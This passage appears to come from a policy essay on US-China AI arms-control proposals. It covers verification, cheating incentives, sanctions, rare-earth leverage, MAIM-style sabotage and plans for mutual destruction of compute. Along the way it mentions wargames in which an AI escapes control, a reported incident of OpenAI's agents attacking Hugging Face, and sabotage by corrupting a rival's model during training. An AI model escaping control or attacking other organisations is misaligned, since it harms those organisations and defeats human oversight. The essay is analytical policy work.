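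| Alerts about serious incidents | Taken, but terms undefined | Taken, but terms undefined | Not addressed |
| People involved in major military actions | Taken, on Bessent's account | Supports human control in general | Leaves the form of control to each state |
| Exchange of testing methods | Expected, not yet announced | Supported in general terms | Not addressed |
| Declaring AI chips to a rival | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed |
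| Inspection of data centres by a rival | Not addressed | Not addressed, but objects to American tracking of chips | Not addressed |
| A common limit on computing power | Refuses anything that would "stifle" AI | Not addressed, but wants more computing for everyone | Not addressed |
| An international authority over AI | Refused | Proposes an organisation for cooperation, without inspectors | Refused |

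The steps the governments have taken so far reveal almost nothing. When a government sends an alert, it tells a rival about one event and chooses what to include. A country would first expose its strength by declaring its chips, and its rivals could test what they had been told only once inspections began.

No government has formally proposed declarations or inspections, so none has clearly refused them. The United States objects to global governance and China values its sovereignty, but both positions would allow the two countries to exchange chip counts and host an equal number of visits. But Beijing would almost certainly raise export controls before declaring any chips, and Washington refused to put that issue on the agenda in September.

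## Incentives, sanctions and threats

A government that has signed a limit on AI can still decide to break it. Suppose it would gain G from a secret project that nobody discovered, would lose L if inspectors found the project, and puts the chance of that at p. Cheating then pays on average when

$$(1-p)G > pL$$

or, rearranged, when p is less than G/(G + L). With G = 10 and L = 40, the chance of detection must exceed 20% to make cheating a bad bet. Those might be the stakes if a government hid a few thousand chips to speed up commercial research. If the hidden chips could give it lasting dominance over its rivals, G might be 360. The chance of detection would then have to exceed 90%, although the inspections and the penalty had not changed.

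The longer a secret project takes, the more chances inspectors have to find it. To have a 90% chance of finding it over ten years, they need only about a 21% chance each year. The AI Futures Project estimates that a hidden programme would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. If so, fairly weak inspections could deter one. If better algorithms shortened the work to a year, inspectors would need a 90% chance of finding the project in that year.

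The inequality leaves out what the rival may be doing. Suppose a government would lose 360 if its rival secretly got ahead, but could prevent this with a secret project of its own unless inspectors found it. With G = 10, L = 40 and p = 50%, a government that cheats only for gain loses 15 on average. But cheating becomes the better choice once the government thinks there is more than a 1 in 12 chance that its rival is cheating. Inspections therefore have to catch cheating and also reassure governments that comply that their rivals are complying too.

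L is also uncertain, because it depends on whether other governments are willing to punish a powerful country. G can be negative, because a government that expected to lose control of a superintelligence would not build one even if nobody were watching. In the discussion of *AI 2040*, one participant considered what would happen if Washington and Beijing both learned of a method efficient enough to run on a few hidden machines. Inspections would then be useless, and the agreement would last only if each government was too frightened of its own AI to cheat.

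### The leader and the laggard

The country that is behind has more reason to sign than the country that is ahead, since a common limit stops the gap from growing. Kokotajlo made this point to a critic who had asked whether *AI 2040* was really a deal. He told 80,000 Hours he guessed that the United States was less likely than China to end up wanting a deal. American officials may take the risk of losing control more seriously, but being ahead makes it easy to believe that everything is fine.

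Both governments can also believe that they are winning. Suppose winning the race is worth 100 and losing is worth nothing. If Washington thinks it has an 80% chance of winning and Beijing thinks it has a 50% chance, they expect 130 between them, and no division of 100 will satisfy both. Now suppose both come to believe the race has a 30% chance of ending in a catastrophe that ruins the prize for everyone. Washington then expects 56 and Beijing 35, which leaves 9 to bargain over. With these numbers, if both governments hold the same estimate of the risk of catastrophe, a deal is possible only when that estimate is above about 23%.

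The United States and China could still fail to agree on who gets the larger payoff. Friedman argues that a shared danger doesn't settle who keeps the technological lead or sets the limits, and that whatever would attract Beijing to Plan A would repel Washington. Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American advantage as containment.

Plan A's supporters expect China to want a deal because it is losing the AI race. *Introducing Plan A* describes the agreement as an enforced tie, which suits the country that is behind. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* put the American advantage in computing power at tenfold in late 2025. The Carnegie Endowment expected the biggest US technology companies to spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, or 2% of US GDP.

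The critic doubts that Beijing sees things this way. The critic estimates that American models were only about eight months ahead in mid-2026, and that China led in batteries, industrial robots, power plants and many other things that AI will need. China is rising and confident, and it would have to lose that confidence within a few years to accept such an invasive agreement. Friedman adds that Chinese leaders might fully understand the dangers and still prefer weaker AI that they control.

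Kokotajlo largely agrees about the present. He thinks Chinese leaders probably believe time is on their side and don't take the risk of losing control of AI very seriously, and that they won't want a deal while both are true. He expects frightening incidents or a widening American lead to change their minds.

Beijing's behaviour so far supports the critic. It discouraged companies from buying the H20, and Chinese buyers ordered few of the better H200s. A government that expected to lose the race for good within a few years would probably have bought every chip it could, even at the risk of depending on an American supplier. If Beijing changes its mind, it may be because the American lead has become impossible to close, and Washington would then have the least reason to share it.

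A shock could change the American and Chinese governments' positions at the same time. Kokotajlo's team has run about 100 exercises in which people play governments and AI companies, most of them starting a few months before AI takes over AI research. The American and Chinese players have sometimes agreed to shut down their data centres, though usually after an AI had escaped control. The exercises are weak evidence of how real presidents would act, because the players are reacting to a scenario that Kokotajlo's team wrote. After a real incident in July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, Kokotajlo raised his estimate of the chance of Plan A only from 15% to 18%, according to Kevin Frazier, who interviewed him for Lawfare.

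Many people in the leading country would not share in its victory. Kokotajlo argues that an American general, or an ordinary employee of an AI company, should fear a president or chief executive who commands the only superintelligence. Even a president can't be sure of winning control of it. This fear could give Americans a stronger motive to accept monitoring than anything China offers, but only if the people who feel it can influence the decision.

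### What a deal could offer

Checking compliance need not cost much. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising the interview with Kokotajlo, report that the equipment would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre, or at most $6.7 billion on spending of $670 billion. The main sacrifice for each side would be the advantage it gives up.

Under Plan A, American companies would publish how they train their models, which Kokotajlo calls a serious concession to China. In return, he says, the United States would keep its lead in computing power, but that lead would shrink from tenfold to less than twofold. According to Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, the plan has the American share of the world's computing power falling from 80% before the deal to 35% in 2040, while China's rises from 8% to 20%.

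Beijing has asked for relief from export controls more clearly than for any other incentive. This relief would give China a reason to stay in an agreement only if Washington could withdraw it. Washington cannot take back chips that have been delivered to China, but an American company that rents out computing power can cut off a customer the same day. Renting would therefore be the better incentive for Washington, though it would also create the dependence on American suppliers that Beijing has spent years trying to escape.

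The export controls have also made a deal harder to carry out. Kokotajlo points out that because of smuggling, even the Chinese government may not know where all of China's chips are. It could want to comply, declare every chip it knew about, and still appear to have cheated when inspectors found more. He favors either enforcing the controls properly or repealing them. The United States might also have to offer an amnesty to anyone who registered smuggled chips, which would annoy the companies that had obeyed the rules.

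Plan A promises other countries a share of the wealth from AI, which could be worth a great deal. In the scenario, AI makes its owners so rich that a citizen's yearly dividend rises from $25,000 in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. But other countries can enforce the promise only while they have leverage. Today Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea can withhold things the AI industry needs. If AI and robots could one day replace their factories, the two leading governments could stop paying, and the other countries could do little about it. They would be wise to ask for ownership of chips and data centres at the start instead of a share of income later.

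Friedman prefers small steps that governments can reverse, such as inspections of some civilian data centres in return for some relief from export controls. Small steps make cheating less tempting. If a gain of 360 came in ten separate parts of 36, and the penalty for cheating at each step were still 40, the chance of detection needed to deter cheating would fall from 90% to 47%. Gains from trade and access to chips can be divided this way, but not those from a breakthrough that delivers dominance all at once.

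### Protecting an autocrat from foreign AI

Kokotajlo told Lawfare that China and Russia might fear an American superintelligence because it could undermine their governments, assassinate their leaders or start revolutions. The most attractive part of an agreement for Xi or Putin might therefore be a guarantee that no foreign AI would overthrow them. This is a difficulty for anyone who supports chip control to prevent permanent dictatorship, because the guarantee would protect authoritarian rulers.

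The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 is a precedent. To end it, President Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba if the Soviet Union removed its missiles. The promise helped avoid a nuclear war, and Fidel Castro governed for another 44 years.

Whether such a guarantee defeats the agreement's purpose depends on the other terms. An autocrat today has little to fear from foreign AI, so a promise to keep it that way would leave him about as secure as he is now. If the agreement also kept him from building an AI that could replace his army and officials, he would still need an heir and the cooperation of people who might refuse orders, and his own generals could still overthrow him. If he could build any AI he liked for use at home, the agreement would remove a foreign threat to him and give his subjects nothing in return.

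Autocrats may not believe the promise. Muammar Gaddafi gave up Libya's nuclear and chemical weapons programmes in 2003 in return for better relations with the West. In 2011 rebels overthrew and killed him with the help of NATO air strikes. North Korea's government has cited Libya as a reason to keep its bombs. A promise not to use AI for propaganda or sabotage would be even harder to trust, because such a campaign might leave no proof of who was behind it.

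### What sanctions did to Russia

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States and more than 30 other countries restricted its access to advanced technology. The coalition included Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, so it controlled almost every step in making the most advanced chips. If sanctions could cut any large country off from chips, they should have cut off Russia.

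Sanctions did not at first reduce Russia's chip imports. The Kyiv School of Economics estimated that Russia's imports of chips and related technology rose from $1.8 billion in 2021 to $2.5 billion in 2022. Traders in Hong Kong, Turkey, the United Arab Emirates and Central Asia bought Western goods and resold them to Russia. China and Hong Kong became by far the biggest suppliers of advanced parts.

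The sanctions raised prices. Researchers at the Bank of Finland found that the price of controlled goods that China sold to Russia rose by 87% between 2021 and 2024, compared with 9% for similar goods sold elsewhere. If Russian buyers had paid the full increase in 2022, the $2.5 billion they spent on chips that year would have bought about a quarter fewer than the $1.8 billion they spent in 2021. In December 2023 Washington threatened foreign banks that financed this trade, and many Chinese banks began to delay or refuse Russian payments. Traders turned to smaller banks and more middlemen, who charged for the risk.

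Most of these were ordinary chips for missiles, drones and factories, but AI chips got through too. Bloomberg reported in October 2024 that an Indian pharmaceutical company had shipped 1,111 Dell servers designed for AI to Russia in five months, for about $300 million. If each server held the usual eight chips, the total was almost 9,000 chips. Running at 40% of capacity, they could exceed the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in just over three days. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take them most of a year.

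So sanctions can keep a country like Russia from competing with the United States and China, but they cannot reliably keep it below a very low limit. They would be much tighter if China joined, as it would under an agreement with the United States. The sanctions also failed in their larger aim. Russia lost access to about $300 billion of its foreign reserves and much of its European gas market, but kept fighting. Putin evidently thought the war was worth these losses, and a ruler who expected AI to secure his power for life might accept even larger ones.

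### Who could punish Washington or Beijing

The United States and China can each veto any punishment by the UN Security Council, and no coalition could isolate either economy as the West tried to isolate Russia's, so each could be punished effectively only by the other.

In April 2025, Trump raised tariffs on Chinese goods to 145%, and China raised its tariffs on American goods to 125%. About a month later, the United States cut its rate to 30% and China cut its rate to 10% during further talks, because trade between the two countries had begun to collapse.

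China's strongest leverage came from rare earths, 17 metals that manufacturers need for strong magnets and many electronic parts. China refines about 90% of the world's supply. That same April it began requiring licences to export seven of them and the magnets made from them. Car makers soon ran short, and Ford closed a factory in Chicago for a week. In the talks that followed, Washington lifted its new restrictions on chip-design software, and in July it agreed to allow sales of Nvidia's H20. Commerce Secretary Lutnick said the H20 decision was part of the bargain over magnets.

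That October China went further, announcing that foreign companies would need its permission to export products containing even tiny amounts of Chinese rare earths, with special scrutiny of products meant for advanced chips and military AI. Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff. Within three weeks, China suspended the new rules for a year, and the United States suspended a rule that would have extended its export controls to thousands of companies owned by blacklisted ones.

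Rare earths would therefore give Beijing a way to punish an American breach of a chip agreement. They would also protect China from punishment for its own breaches, since Washington would expect it to cut off magnet exports again. This leverage will weaken as other countries build mines and refineries, which takes years. In the meantime, governments with such strong leverage are likely to use it in other disputes as well. A quarrel over tariffs could lead either side to threaten to leave the agreement.

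For a leading power, the main penalty for cheating would probably be the end of the agreement. The rival would stop limiting its own AI, and the cheat would lose any benefits it had been getting from the agreement. Shared benefits therefore give a government a reason to join, and they also increase L because the government would lose them if the agreement ended.

### Threats of sabotage

Some analysts expect rivals to restrain each other by force, with or without a treaty. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang described Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. They argued that if one country tried to gain dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded, and that no country would try because it would know this. The name recalls mutual assured destruction,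 the Cold War standoff in which neither side dared to attack because the other could still destroy it in return.

Barnett and Scher describe how sabotage could escalate. A rival might begin with cyberattacks, then corrupt a model during training, and finally destroy data centres or the factories that supply them. To avoid provoking such attacks, a government might police its own companies, or even give up some of its AI infrastructure so that rivals had more time to react to a sudden move. The United States and the Soviet Union similarly limited missile defences in 1972 to keep deterrence stable.

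Sabotage has slowed a dangerous project without starting a war. The Stuxnet computer worm, generally attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010. But Iran replaced them and later installed many more.

Wildeford objects in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that nuclear deterrence relies on a clear red line, a recognizable nuclear attack, and that AI has no equivalent. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that the threat of sabotage works only if there is some level of progress that rivals can notice in time to stop it. Otherwise, a government might wait for certainty and act too late, or attack a harmless project on suspicion.

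The people being threatened also have to understand the threat. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that this kind of deterrence can slow leaders down without a crisis only if they already believe in it, and that there is always someone who doesn't understand the threat. It predicts that any such arrangement will be temporary, since better chips and algorithms will make dangerous projects smaller and harder to find. It also warns that attacks on data centres could escalate to nuclear war, though it says an unrestrained race carries a similar danger.

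Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned a lead in AI into permanent superiority. They argue that governments will be tempted to sabotage one another whatever analysts recommend, so it is more useful to ask how to make that temptation less dangerous. This is a persuasive prediction about frightened governments but a less persuasive plan, because the measures that would make sabotage safer, such as agreed red lines and a clear view of each other's projects, require much of the cooperation that a treaty would.

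MAIM would give Russia more influence than any treaty has offered it. Russia has skilled hackers and nuclear weapons, so it could threaten American and Chinese projects, and it has few data centres of its own to lose. MAIM would not help the citizens of an autocracy, because a government that might risk war to stop a rival from dominating the world would be very unlikely to do so to stop that rival from reading its own people's messages.

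### Mutually assured compute destruction

Plan A includes a similar threat inside an agreement. Friedman notes that the plan's own analysis gives a roughly 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years. If that happened, the world would have far more chips than when the agreement began, and everyone would start racing again, much faster than before.

Tom Davidson, who studies AI-enabled coups, calls these chips "dry tinder". By Forethought's reckoning, the world would have about 100 times as much computing power in 2033 as at the start of the deal, and about 10,000 times as much in 2040. It quotes an estimate by the AI Futures Project that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion about five times faster. Kokotajlo gave Lawfare a lower figure of about three. If the explosion would have taken a year without the deal, it would take:

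| Effect of ten times as many chips | If the deal collapses in 2033 | If it collapses in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Three times faster | 6 weeks | 4.5 days |
| Five times faster | 2 weeks | 14 hours |

Under the plan, each side should be able to destroy the other's new data centres if the deal breaks down. New chips would stop working unless they kept receiving a coded message from the rival government. As a cruder safeguard in case someone disabled this mechanism, the United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, where China could easily seize them, and China would build its own in Canada. Kokotajlo described this to Lawfare as a fail-safe. If the two countries were going to attack each other's data centres anyway, he would rather they did it in remote places than by firing missiles at Virginia.

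Davidson doubts that either side would carry out the threat. Russia doesn't launch its missiles because it knows the United States would launch too. Similarly, China wouldn't destroy American data centres, because it would then lose its own. This undermines the threat, which has to be credible to work. A cheat could also copy its best model to a safe place before the attack. To prevent quick rebuilding, the other side would then have to destroy chip factories and robots as well, and with them most of the economy.

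Kokotajlo replies that carrying out the threat is meant to be enormously harmful, so that nobody uses it over a tariff. A government would carry it out only to prevent something even worse. If other countries thought a new AI project was probably safe, they might let it go ahead, though he admits they could be wrong. He thinks the world would still be better off than without the deal, because everyone would have had years to study the evidence. His reply is fair for a public project but weaker for a secret one that could finish within two weeks.

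Someone also has to recognise the danger in time. The critic of *AI 2040* observes that radar can detect missiles in flight, whereas the warning of an AI takeover would come from experts who often disagree. Friedman worries about false alarms. Submarines carrying nuclear missiles can survive a first strike, so their owners can wait and check whether an alarm is real. A data centre in Mongolia could not survive one, so its owner would be under pressure to use it or to attack first.

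The two sides would not have the same amount to lose. The critic suggests that if China's economy depended less on AI chips, Beijing could destroy everyone's chips for an advantage unrelated to safety. By Forethought's figures, however, destroying the chips would weaken China's position in AI. Each country would keep some older chips in storage, roughly in proportion to what it had before the deal, so China would go from having more than half as much computing power as the United States to having a tenth. China might gain in trade and manufacturing while losing badly in AI. Neither government could be sure which the other cared about more, and that uncertainty would make the threat less stable.

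Canada and Mongolia might not agree to host the chips, but Kokotajlo says other countries could take their place, and that hosting would be attractive because it would give them power over the chips. Hosting could be complicated in a country like Mongolia, where a million H100s would need about 1.4 gigawatts, nearly as much as the whole country's peak electricity demand in the mid-2020s. Mongolia also borders only China and Russia, so American engineers and equipment could reach it only through or over one of them, which would give Russia new leverage over American AI.

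Davidson suggests letting reliable AI systems bomb a cheat's data centres without waiting for human approval, which would make the threat believable. But this would break the promise to keep people involved in major military actions, which Bessent says Trump and Xi made in Shenzhen. It would also remove the officers who might recognise a false alarm, as the Soviet lieutenant colonel Stanislav Petrov did in 1983 when a satellite system wrongly reported American missiles.

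Davidson would rather avoid the problem by limiting the number of chips and letting algorithms improve slowly. If the deal collapsed, everyone would have to build more data centres before they could race at full speed. Governments could also switch to building more chips later if that looked safer, which would be much easier than destroying chips they already had. Kokotajlo calls this a reasonable alternative, but notes that nobody can uninvent an algorithm.

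Others want to make losing the race less frightening. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurances and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, argue that it is dangerous to believe that whoever comes first will gain an overwhelming advantage. They would protect the American AI industry well enough to survive an attack. In the earlier example, a government that would lose 360 by falling behind was tempted to cheat once it saw a 1 in 12 chance that its rival was cheating. If better defences cut that loss to 36, it would not be tempted until the chance reached 5 in 6.
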